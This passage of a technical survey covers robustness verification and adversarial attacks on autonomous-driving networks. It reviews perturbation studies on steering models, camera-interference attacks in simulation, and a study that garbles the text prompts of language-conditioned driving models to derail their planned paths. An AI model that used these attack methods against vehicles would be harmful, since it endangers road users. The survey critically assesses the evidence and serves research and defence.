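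For larger networks, tools combine such bounds with splitting, in a method called branch and bound, described in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The tool calculates a lower bound on how far the output stays inside the permitted range. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the tool picks a ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate problems, and bounds each one again. The property holds once every branch has a positive bound. The number of branches can still reach 2ⁿ, but good bounds let the tool stop splitting most of them early. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bound nearly always improves with each split, so their program splits several ReLUs at once and skips the calculations in between. On 500 problems with small-image classifiers, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

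The VNN-COMP competition compares these tools every year. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

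The competition's smallest network has about a hundred parameters and its largest has 138 million, so DAVE-2, with 250,000, would fall within that range. However, a network can be in the competition without any tool proving anything about it, because a tool that runs out of time scores zero. The largest network came with 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

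Designers can also limit a network's sensitivity before training begins. If every layer's weight matrix has a norm of 1, the product of the norms is also 1, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, whatever the training data. One way to keep a layer within the limit is to divide its weight matrix by its norm. According to Brau and colleagues, building networks from such layers is by far the most common design of this type.

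For a steering output, the angle then stays within a tolerance of Δ for every perturbation of Euclidean length up to

ε = Δ / L

This holds at every image and takes no search at all. For a planner that scores candidate paths, a better limit than the earlier gap / 2L is available. If L limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list of scores, the choice cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < gap / (√2 L)

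The earlier limit allowed both scores to change by the full L‖δ‖. Here the two changes, taken together as a vector, have length at most L‖δ‖, so the gap between the scores can shrink by at most √2 L‖δ‖. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.4, the guarantee covers input changes of size up to 0.28 instead of 0.2. The planner already has both scores, so checking the guarantee takes no more computation than running the network once. An exact verifier is far too slow to check every frame on the road.

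The limit also restricts responses the car needs. The change of traffic light in the earlier example has a Euclidean length of 4.4 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Suppose a network outputs braking in m/s² and has L = 1. When the light turns red, its braking can rise by at most 4.4 m/s². If the light is still far away and changes only two pixels instead of 32, the maximum is 1.1 m/s², and the car has to come closer before it can brake harder. The designer can choose a larger L, but this raises the maximum effect of harmful perturbations in the same proportion.

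A known constant is also of little use if the scores are close together. Training therefore has to produce large gaps between the scores while keeping the network accurate, which is the other part of the task Brau and colleagues describe.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for a classifier without examining its weights. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The guarantee applies to this vote and not to the original classifier. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most frequent answers, the vote cannot change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

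R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.25 and these two probabilities, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the answers, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that get the winning answer from the rest. If 90 per cent of the copies fall on the winning side, the image must lie 1.28 standard deviations (0.32) from the boundary. Moving the image that far towards the boundary ties the vote. In any other arrangement, reaching a tie takes at least as large a move.

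A radius of 0.32 is small for a camera image. Spread evenly over the 633,600 values of an 800-by-264 colour image, it allows each value to change by about 0.0004, a tenth of one grey level. The noise in the vote has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, about 600 times as much, and the classifier has to give the same answer nine times out of ten despite this noise. A perturbation concentrated in a few pixels can change each of them more, but changing one colour value of a single pixel from 0 to 1 exceeds the radius.

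Brau and colleagues name two further drawbacks. First, the vote takes many runs of the network. With 1,000 noisy copies of each frame and ten frames a second, for example, the network has to run 10,000 times a second. Second, the tool has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and more confidence requires more runs.

### Steering angles and other numerical outputs

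Almost any change to an image will move a predicted steering angle slightly, so a robustness guarantee for steering needs a tolerance. A classifier doesn't need one because its answer either changes or stays the same. In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, Cheng (2019) suggests basing the tolerance on the contract between a carmaker and its supplier, or on the disagreement among human labels. When people marked the lane centre twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two marks were often 10 pixels apart, so a smaller deviation by the network can hardly count as an error.

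Cheng also builds the tolerance into training. The method works with the numbers at a chosen hidden layer instead of the pixels. For each training image, it lets each of these numbers shift by up to a limit κ, calculates bounds on the resulting output, and penalises any part of the range between them that falls outside the tolerance. If the penalty reaches zero for every training image, then any new image whose hidden numbers all lie within κ of those of some training image provably gets an output within the tolerance of that training image's label.

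Training can produce a guarantee, but only if it calculates bounds during the process, which ordinary training doesn't do. The theorem also doesn't rule out wrong steering on a new street. If the network fails to detect a cyclist there, the new street may match an old one at the hidden layer. The output is then guaranteed to be close to the correct steering for the old street, even though the cyclist requires different steering.

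For smooth networks, whose slope changes gradually instead of jumping as it does in a ReLU network, a tighter limit on the output change than Lε is available. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, start from the simple limit and improve it with the slope at the image itself. If M limits how fast the gradient can change, the output can rise by at most

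‖∇f(x)‖ε + ½Mε²

Suppose L is 4 degrees per unit, the gradient at this image has length 1, and M is 10. For ε = 0.1, the simple limit is 0.4 degrees and the improved limit is 0.15 degrees. The improved limit is smaller until ε reaches 0.6. Entesari and Fazlyab extend the idea to curvature, which helps most for small perturbations.

Randomised smoothing needs a change too, because steering angles have no majority. One possibility is to average the outputs over the noisy copies. If the outputs always lie between −10 and 10 degrees, a range of 20, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most

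20 / (σ√(2π))

With σ = 0.25, this is about 32 degrees per unit, so a tolerance of 1 degree gives a safe radius of about 0.03, a tenth of the radius in the voting example.

### Proofs for vehicle controllers

Proofs now exist for networks that steer from camera images, but only in simulation. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) recorded images and steering commands from a car following a custom track in the CARLA driving simulator. They reduced each image to 80 by 64 grey pixels and kept little more than the lane markings. They then trained two steering networks on this data, NvidiaNet and ResNet18. ResNet18 is an 18-layer design common in image recognition.

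They trained a second model to encode each image as eight numbers and redraw the image from them, so they could check changes to those numbers rather than all possible changes to 5,120 pixels. They collected the codes of images that call for similar steering, for instance between 0.1 and 0.4 to one side, and enclosed them in a region with flat sides. They then connected the redrawing part of the model to the steering network and used α,β-CROWN to check whether every code in the region leads to steering in the right range.

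Two of the properties required the steering to have the correct sign. The other three required it to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4. With ordinary images, both networks satisfied all five, and each proof took less than a second. Parameshwaran and Wang then repeated the checks with models also trained on images with varying brightness or motion blur. Of 50 checks, 45 succeeded, nearly all in under a second.

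Four of the five failures concerned steering between 0.1 and 0.4. In the fifth, the tool could not rule out a wrong sign for ResNet18 when brightness varied between 50 and 150 per cent of normal. Parameshwaran and Wang count a property as failed whenever the tool does not prove it, so some of the five properties may still be true.

They also applied the tool directly to the pixels to check the two sign properties under brightness changes. All four proofs succeeded and took 3 to 5 seconds, roughly ten times as long as with the codes. This is a good result for networks that steer from images, but it depends on very small images and a simple road. A colour image of 800 by 264 pixels has more than a hundred times as many values as the images used here.

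The eight-number proofs also depend on how well the second model redraws images. They cover every image the model can draw from a code in the region, but a real camera image never exactly matches any of these. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that redrawing an image hardly changes the steering, and aim for a difference of about 1 per cent. They can measure this difference on recorded images but have not proved that it stays small for others.

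The 2026 competition included other driving tasks. One benchmark covered adaptive cruise control, which regulates a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. It had one network and 50 properties, with about 100 seconds for each property. Another contained networks for recognising traffic signs with up to 1.7 million parameters.

All of these proofs concern single outputs, and a car acts on thousands of them in a row. Wang and colleagues outline how to extend a proof over time. They first bound how far a perturbation can shift the network's estimate of the car's position, then calculate every position the car could reach if each estimate is wrong by up to that amount. Suppose a car corrects a fifth of its estimated distance from the lane centre at each step, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres. If the car starts within 0.1 metres of the centre, its distance after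 the next step is at most

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres

The same holds for every later step, so the car never leaves this strip.

In 2021 Wang and colleagues could not yet carry out the whole procedure on one system. They calculated error bounds for small networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and studied the control problem separately with an assumed error. They also assumed that the network makes no error on an unperturbed image. That error is very hard to bound in general, because doing so requires knowing the correct answer for every image.

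### Errors in the proof itself

A robustness guarantee computed by a program can be false if the program has a bug. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) demonstrates this with an existing tool that derives guarantees from Lipschitz constants. The researchers trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This left the classifier's behaviour practically unchanged, but a bug in the tool made it calculate a constant that was far too small. The tool certified 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test digits as correctly classified and safe against perturbations of length up to 1.58. The researchers found perturbations within that limit that changed the classification of 8,682 of the certified digits.

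A second bug made the tool certify any output whose scores were all equal, which is the least stable output possible. A third problem was that rounding made the tool calculate a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with tiny weights. In response, Tobler and colleagues wrote a new program that calculates with exact fractions, and used separate software to prove that its code does what it should. They note that some rounding issues remain, because the network itself runs on rounded numbers.

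Rounding also causes problems in the competition, because a counterexample close to the limit can be valid on one computer and invalid on another. The organisers therefore fixed the software version used for checking and treat narrow cases separately. They can check a claimed counterexample by running the network, but there is no such quick test for a claimed proof. When two tools disagree, they accept the violation if the counterexample is valid. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one.

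### Input sets nobody has written down

A proof covers only the set of inputs in its statement. One set that is easy to define contains every image that differs from a single recorded frame by at most one grey level in each value, but this set is tiny. A car on the same street will almost certainly never see any of these images, because moving the camera by a few centimetres changes many values by more than one level. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that local robustness at the points checked need not hold at others, and they had not settled how to choose the points.

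Some wider sets of images can also be defined exactly. Multiplying every pixel value by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 gives a range of brightness, and a short formula describes motion blur. But no known formula defines exactly the set of images that show a rainy street. Rain puts drops on the lens, spray behind lorries and reflections of headlamps on the road, and it changes how pedestrians and drivers behave.

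A trained image generator can replace the missing formula, as it did in the work of Parameshwaran and Wang. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a generator that produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which sets the distance. A verifier can cover all permitted values of these numbers, and therefore every image the generator can produce from them. But the only way to find out whether these images include real rainy streets is to compare the generator with a finite number of recordings.

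The statement also requires specifying the correct output for every image in the set. Robustness avoids this requirement by comparing the network's outputs only with each other. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate therefore shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network overlooks a pedestrian in one image, a valid proof of local robustness may guarantee that it also overlooks her in every similar image.

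## Worst-case perturbations tested on driving networks

A worst-case test starts from one image and searches for the perturbation within a size limit ε that changes the network's output the most. M(ε) is the size of that change. A search rarely finds the maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on M(ε), while a proof gives an upper bound. If a search changes the steering by 2 degrees and a verifier proves that no permitted perturbation can change it by more than 5, M(ε) is between 2 and 5 degrees. A search that finds no harmful perturbation doesn't show that the network is safe, because a better search might find one.

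Worst-case tests also don't measure how often failures occur in driving, because sensor noise will almost never reproduce the perturbation that a search finds. A success rate of 98 per cent means that the search succeeded in 98 of every 100 attempts, not that a car would steer wrongly on 98 per cent of the images its camera records.

### Early tests on steering networks

In 2019, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues searched for worst-case perturbations of road images and moved one predicted steering angle by 2 degrees. The same year, Boloor and colleagues painted black lines on the road surface in the CARLA simulator instead of editing the images directly, and looked for positions where the lines made end-to-end models steer off course. The lines had to affect the model over a series of frames as the car moved.

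*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared five search methods on three steering networks: a version of DAVE-2, a network called Epoch, and an image classifier adapted to steering. All three were trained on 33,805 real road images. The networks output steering on a scale from −1 to 1, and an attack succeeded if it moved the output by more than 0.3, about three times the networks' typical error of 0.09 to 0.11 on ordinary test images.

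When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, four of the five methods succeeded about 98 per cent of the time on average, and the fifth succeeded 36 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues attribute the fifth method's low score to its simplicity, since it only repeats the gradient-sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues several times. But the methods also worked under different size limits. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, Deng and colleagues set the fifth method's size parameter to 0.01 and ran it for five rounds. Another method, which uses an image generator, could change a pixel by up to 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. Others had no fixed limit, only a penalty for large changes. The 98 per cent average is therefore evidence that these networks can fail badly, but not that they fail within one small ε.

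Deng and colleagues also tested attackers who don't know the target network. Such an attacker trains a substitute network, designs the perturbation for that, and hopes it also works on the target. The average success rate fell to about 4 per cent, counting only three of the five methods because the other two need information from the target network while it runs.

None of the four defences tested stopped all five perturbation methods. Adding perturbed images to the training data reduced the success of only two methods, as did distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first one's internal values as well as its outputs. A third defence monitored the graphics processor for the extra work of computing perturbations during the drive. It reliably detected the same two methods and, to some extent, the image generator, but a perturbation computed in advance adds little work for it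 to detect.

The fourth defence, feature squeezing, simplifies each image by reducing its colours or smoothing it, and raises an alarm if this changes the steering too much. In one setting it detected more than 78 per cent of the images perturbed by each method, but false alarms ran as high as 40 per cent, which would be four a second at ten frames a second. Some defences designed for classifiers do not suit steering. Randomly rotating an image, for example, changes which way the road appears to bend, although it would not change the correct label for a picture of a dog.

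### One pattern for a whole clip

Some of those five methods reuse one perturbation for many images. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) extended this to steering and speed together. For each of 14 driving clips, 15 to 66 frames long, it searched for one pattern that would make a network steer right and speed up in every frame. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 2 of 255 levels in simulated clips and 5 in real ones.

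The method had full access to three networks. CILRS and CILR, two closely related models from 2019, drive in simulation, while MotionTransformer works on real footage. The table gives the average changes in the intended direction, with predicted acceleration converted to speed.

| Network | Clips | Pixel limit | Steering change | Speed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | simulated | 2 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
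| CILR | simulated | 2 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | real | 5 | 3.54° | 11.0 km/h |

In one clip where the car should stop at a red light, the pattern changed CILRS's steering by an average of 41.9 degrees and raised its speed by 26.3 km/h. These are very large effects for a change of two levels out of 255.

The estimated worst case depends heavily on the search method. In the same experiment, under the same pixel limit, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues changed CILRS's steering by only 1.0 degree on average, about a thirtieth of the change Zhang and colleagues found. The true maximum may be higher than both estimates.

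MotionTransformer's output changed much less on average, despite the larger pixel limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the network also receives optical flow, a record of how points move between frames, which they did not perturb. But it also differs from the other two networks in design and training data, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. The change also varied widely between clips, from 0.74 degrees on one to 8.15 on another.

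These patterns are less universal than the method's name suggests, because Zhang and colleagues designed each one on the frames of a clip and measured its effect on the same frames. The results therefore do not show that a pattern would work on a different street. The tests were also open-loop, so they cannot show where the car would have gone.

### Garbled text

Some newer driving models also take text as input, which can be perturbed too. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two NVIDIA models that write out reasons before planning a path: Alpamayo 1, described in *Alpamayo-R1*, and Alpamayo 1.5, which adds training by reward. They did not change the camera images, only the text prompt, by changing capital letters, scrambling words or altering single characters.

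The open-loop test used up to 100 garbled versions of the prompt for each of 195 driving samples. An attack succeeded if any version increased the path's average error by more than 1 metre, which happened on 33.6 per cent of samples with Alpamayo 1 and 11.5 per cent with Alpamayo 1.5. Changing the meaning of the models' written reasons was much easier, with success rates of 76 to 89 per cent for Alpamayo 1 and 42 to 63 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the reasoning the attack targeted. But changes in the reasons were only weakly related to changes in the path.

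Path attacks on Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded on 11.5 per cent of 195 samples, or about 22. In those samples, the attacks raised the collision rate from 0 to 10.7 per cent, which is two or three collisions.

The closed-loop test used 50 simulated clips and applied one random garbling each time the model ran, without any search, so it tested corruption rather than the worst case. Teymoorianfard and colleagues report that the car strayed from its course in 72 per cent of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent with Alpamayo 1.5. These rates are not comparable with the open-loop ones, because a success here meant that the car was further from the recorded position than in a run with a clean prompt, by more than a set margin, for several consecutive steps. Small errors can build up in closed loop, but two clean runs also drift apart because the simulator is partly random. Comparing clean runs with each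 other would show how often they differ by more than the margin by chance. For Alpamayo 1, garbling added about three or four collisions.

The meaning of a prompt had little effect on either model, and less than its spelling did. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues wrote clear but malicious instructions, the average path error was between 0.84 and 0.88 metres, compared with 0.93 for a neutral prompt. Longer prompts also made path attacks on Alpamayo 1 easier, raising success from 15.4 per cent at 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 53.0 per cent at 51. Each extra token is something else the attack can change, much like an extra pixel in an image.

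The researchers partly defended against the attack by converting the text to lower case, removing stray symbols and replacing misspelt words with the closest match from a small vocabulary. This cut the attack's success rate at changing the reasoning as a whole from 83.6 to 42.8 per cent. Images have no comparable dictionary of correct inputs. A carmaker could also prevent garbling of the main prompt by fixing its wording in software, but Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, and garbling those was about as effective.

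### Closed-loop driving in CARLA

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, while they drove through dense simulated traffic. Both models combine cameras with LiDAR, and Interfuser also has a safety controller that constrains the network's plan before the car acts on it. The attacks changed only the camera images, and the attacker could neither inspect the models nor query them.

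The tests used three kinds of attack. The first blurred the images, imitating the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser. The second added ghost objects as a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 4 or 8. The third added coloured stripes, imitating electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits. Each attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames a second.

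The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence:

score = route completed × 0.5^(pedestrians hit) × 0.6^(vehicles hit) × 0.7^(red lights run) × …

A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60, and one that runs a single red light scores 70. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.24. The results of Sahu and colleagues under attack were:

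| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | every 4th | every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | every 4th | every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Stripes, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
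| Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

The clearest result is for blur on every frame. Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65 per cent of the route. That many offences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the blur is easy to see and removes information that the car needs, and a human driver with equally blurred vision would slow down or stop. The result therefore does not show that an imperceptible change can cause the same damage.

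The ghost objects are closer to a small perturbation, and their results are erratic. With a limit of 4, Transfuser scored 23.4 when the attack altered every frame but only 1.1 when it altered every fourth frame. Averaged over the three intervals, Interfuser's score fell from about 61 to 42 when the limit doubled, while Transfuser's stayed nearly the same, at 28 and 29. These averages support Sahu and colleagues' statement that ghost objects become more effective as the limit rises for Interfuser, but not for Transfuser.

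Interfuser beat its baseline in three of the 18 attacked settings, with a perfect score each time. Its baseline was low because it drove so cautiously, with unnecessary stops, that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of the 18 settings. The perturbations may have made it drive less cautiously, or another clean run might also have finished.

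The published numbers aren't enough to settle this. Every test used the same 1,130-metre route, and Sahu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Each score probably comes from a single drive, because the offence counts are all whole numbers and many scores, such as 60, 70 and 42, are exactly what one or two offences would produce. Averages over several runs would rarely look like this. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator is partly random and that one slightly different action can change how the surrounding traffic behaves.

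When each score comes from a single drive, one unlucky encounter can lower it by 30 to 50 points. Transfuser's baseline of 100 is the highest possible score, so a second clean run could only match it or score lower. The results support the claim that strong camera interference can severely impair these models' driving, but there are too few runs to rank the weaker attacks or to show that altering every fourth frame is worse than altering every frame. Ten clean runs and ten attacked runs in each setting would have been far more informative.

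### The perfect detector

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between overlapping images from three cameras, and between each set of images and the previous one. It labels the current images as clean, blurred, containing ghost objects or striped. They trained it on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, and it labelled every test example correctly.

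Testing on a new route showed that the detector had not simply memorised the scenery. But the test included only the three attacks used in training, and the simulated attacker knew nothing about the detector and did not try to evade it. Success on some attacks may not carry over to others. In the same paper, two methods that look for unusual images without learning specific attacks detected all the blur but none of the ghost objects. The trained detector would not necessarily miss a new attack, but its perfect score is no evidence that it would catch one.

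The score also does not rule out frequent false alarms. The test included 1,780 clean examples, and zero errors in that many independent trials are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3/1,780, or 0.17 per cent. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean around 120 false alarms an hour. After an alarm, the car needs a safe fallback. Sahu and colleagues propose switching to a backup controller that would park the car, but leave this to future work.

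### What the attacker has to know

A common objection to worst-case tests is that real attackers rarely have the access these tests assume. The strongest results, from Deng and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, require the network's weights and the ability to alter images between the camera and the network. An attacker with that much control of a car's computer could probably change the steering command directly, without needing a subtle perturbation.

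This is a persuasive argument about crime, but a weaker objection to the claim that a small input change can sharply alter a driving network's output. That claim requires only that such a change exists, and M(ε) does not depend on who knows the weights. Access to the weights matters for estimating how likely an attack is, but neither the 98 per cent nor the 4 per cent is an estimate of that likelihood.

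One reply to the objection is that perturbations can transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues saw considerable transfer between digit classifiers, but the evidence for steering networks is weaker. Deng and colleagues measured a transfer rate of 4 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues found that patterns designed for CILRS had little effect on CILR, although the two networks share most of their design and training data.

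An attack built on one network can transfer to another but have too little effect to matter. In the earlier example with 633,600 pixel values, perfectly aligned changes move the steering by 2.5 degrees and random ones by about 0.003. An attacker might align the changes with a substitute network whose weights have the same sign as the target's for 52 per cent of the values. Then 52 per cent of the changes move the steering in the intended direction and 48 per cent move it the other way, leaving 4 per cent of the full effect, or 0.1 degrees. That is about 32 times the effect of random changes, but a driver would hardly notice it.

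Deng and colleagues conclude that companies should keep their networks confidential. Secrecy makes an attack harder, but it doesn't make the network less sensitive. It also can't protect networks whose weights anyone can already download, such as those used by Sahu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

Physical attacks need no access to the car's computer. Examples include Boloor and colleagues' painted lines and the roadside billboards used by other researchers. These changes are usually visible, so they don't meet the condition that the perturbation be imperceptible. Sahu and colleagues only simulated the effects of sound and interference on the images, so their scores don't show whether someone at the roadside could produce the same blur in a passing car. Deng and colleagues mention a demonstration on a commercial system, in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab used adversarial images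 to make Tesla's Autopilot turn on the windscreen wipers when it was not raining.

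## From a wrong output to a driving failure

On the road, a driving network's output changes its next input, and this feedback can cancel an error or make it larger. A large error in a test on recorded images may therefore be harmless on the road, while a small one may lead to a crash.

### One degree of steering

Suppose a perturbation makes the front wheels point 1 degree too far to the right. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles then follows a circle with a radius of

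2.8 / tan 1° ≈ 160 metres

After s metres, the car is about s² / (2 × 160) metres to the side of where it should be. After 20 metres, which take 3.6 seconds at 20 km/h, it is off by 1.25 metres, enough to hit a parked car in a narrow street. After 40 metres it would be off by 5 metres, because it keeps turning further away from its proper heading.

Now suppose the error has the same size but changes sign with every frame. At 30 frames a second, the car travels about 19 centimetres per frame, so each error turns it by only 0.07 degrees before the next one turns it back. After 20 metres, the car is about 1 centimetre off its line. Yet the average squared error over the recording is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the sign or order of the errors.

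The lasting error shifts the car by 1.25 metres only if nothing corrects it. If the network steers back by 4 degrees for every metre the car is off its line, and straightens up as the car returns, the drift stops 25 centimetres from the line, where the correction equals the error. If it steers back by only half a degree per metre, the car ends up 2 metres off.

A perturbation can therefore do harm by weakening the correction when the car is off its line, even if it hardly changes the output when the car is on it. A test on recordings of good driving would probably miss this, because such recordings rarely show the car off its line.

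The same reasoning applies to any error that carries over from one step to the next. If e is the car's offset, a the fraction of it that remains after each step, and d the new error added at each step, then

e(next) = a × e + d

If each error d is 1 centimetre and a is 0.9, the offset never exceeds 10 centimetres. With the same error, the offset after 100 steps is 1 metre if a is 1 and 26 metres if a is 1.05.

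### A bound that grows with the square of time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can go for a network that learns by copying an expert. Standard learning theory assumes that the inputs in use come from the same source as those in training. An imitating driver breaks this assumption, because its own actions determine which inputs come next. The bound is easiest to read in the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

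J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the expected total cost when the network drives for T steps, and J(π*) is the expert's cost. The cost of each step is between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

The square comes from assuming the worst case after the network's first mistake. That mistake may happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. It may take the car somewhere the expert never went, where training doesn't guarantee how the network will act, so every remaining step may have a cost of 1. Multiplying the T steps by the probability ε and a cost of up to T gives a limit of about εT², which quadruples when the number of steps doubles. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake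 affected only one step.

Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do show quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. But the bound is an upper limit, so a given car may do better. It also quickly becomes uninformative as drives get longer, because the total penalty over T steps can never exceed T. On a two-minute drive of 3,840 frames, the bound rules out total failure only if the network differs from the expert on fewer than one frame in 3,840.

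The limit is much lower if mistakes are easy to undo. If the expert could take over after any mistake and recover at an extra cost of at most u, the extra cost of the whole drive would be at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to time. This limit holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations the network itself gets into. Ross and colleagues therefore let the network drive during training, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, and add the answers to the training data. The shifted views in DAVE-2's training data serve a similar purpose.

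Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth comes partly from the training objective. They analyse a network trained to maximise the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the expert's actions. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to T if some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the same network acts at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between network and expert, relative to the total reward, did not grow as the task became longer. They still expect instability in practice, and say that current theory is too coarse to explain when it occurs.

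### Continuous actions

The 2010 bound is uninformative for steering because it counts any difference from the driver's angle as a mistake. If the driver steers 3.00 degrees and the network outputs 3.01, the network is wrong. A network will almost never match the angle exactly, so ε is close to 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this objection to both the 2010 bound and the newer analysis by Foster and colleagues. They prove that a learner can get its average error on a simple continuous function arbitrarily close to zero and still get the exact value wrong every time.

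They therefore measure the average size of the error, and the worst case becomes exponential. In a family of problems they constructed, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's data to a small value ε, but any smooth, deterministic policy it learns has an error in use, on at least one of the problems, of at least

C × min(1.05^H × ε, 1/(ML²))

H is the number of steps, C is a constant that does not depend on H, L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and M is a limit on how fast the policy's slope can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. This growth occurs even though the systems are stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when they are left alone and when the expert controls them.

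A one-dimensional example shows the main difficulty. In one version of a system, an offset x grows by 10 per cent at each step and stays on the same side. In the other, it grows at the same rate but changes sides at each step. The learner's data do not show which version it is dealing with. Subtracting 1.1x cancels the offset in the first version but turns x into −2.2x in the second. Adding 1.1x has the opposite effect, and doing nothing lets the offset grow in both. No fixed multiple of x shrinks the offset in both versions, so every smooth policy fails on at least one of them. The full proof uses systems with more dimensions, in which doing nothing would be safe but copying the expert requires actions that make one version unstable.

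Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on their constructed system. During training, the networks' error on held-out expert data fell while their error when controlling the system rose, and random actions did better than any of the learned policies. Executing eight actions in a row before observing the state again removed the exponential growth in error.

This does not support the claim that non-linearity makes driving networks fail. The theorem applies to *smooth* policies, and a policy that changes abruptly near zero is one of the ways to avoid its guaranteed error. That error is also capped at 1/(ML²), and the cap is lower for steeper policies.

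It is uncertain how much of this applies to cars. The theorem depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions, but engineers know quite well how a car responds to steering. A car with its wheels held straight is also a different kind of system, because a wrong heading makes it drift at a constant rate, and the drift neither dies away nor grows exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the expert's driving is stable and its recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, the limit on a smooth imitator's error rises only in proportion to the number of steps. If a system is unstable without control and the recordings lack this spread, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

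### Scores on recordings and in driving

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared many driving networks' prediction errors on recorded driving with how well they drove in a realistic simulator, and found the two "surprisingly weakly correlated". Replacing the mean squared error with better-designed measures raised the correlation by more than 60 per cent.

Besides feedback, Guan and colleagues give three reasons for the disagreement. Open-loop scores often penalise a safe path only because it differs from the driver's. The other road users in a recording do not react to the car. A vehicle's motion also depends on its controller, the simulator's physics and chance events, which the recording may not capture.

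Newer open-loop scores, such as those of NAVSIM, check a planned path for collisions and rule violations instead of only measuring its distance from the driver's path. Guan and colleagues report that these scores predict closed-loop driving better than distance alone, though some models still rank differently in closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers can easily game simple open-loop scores.

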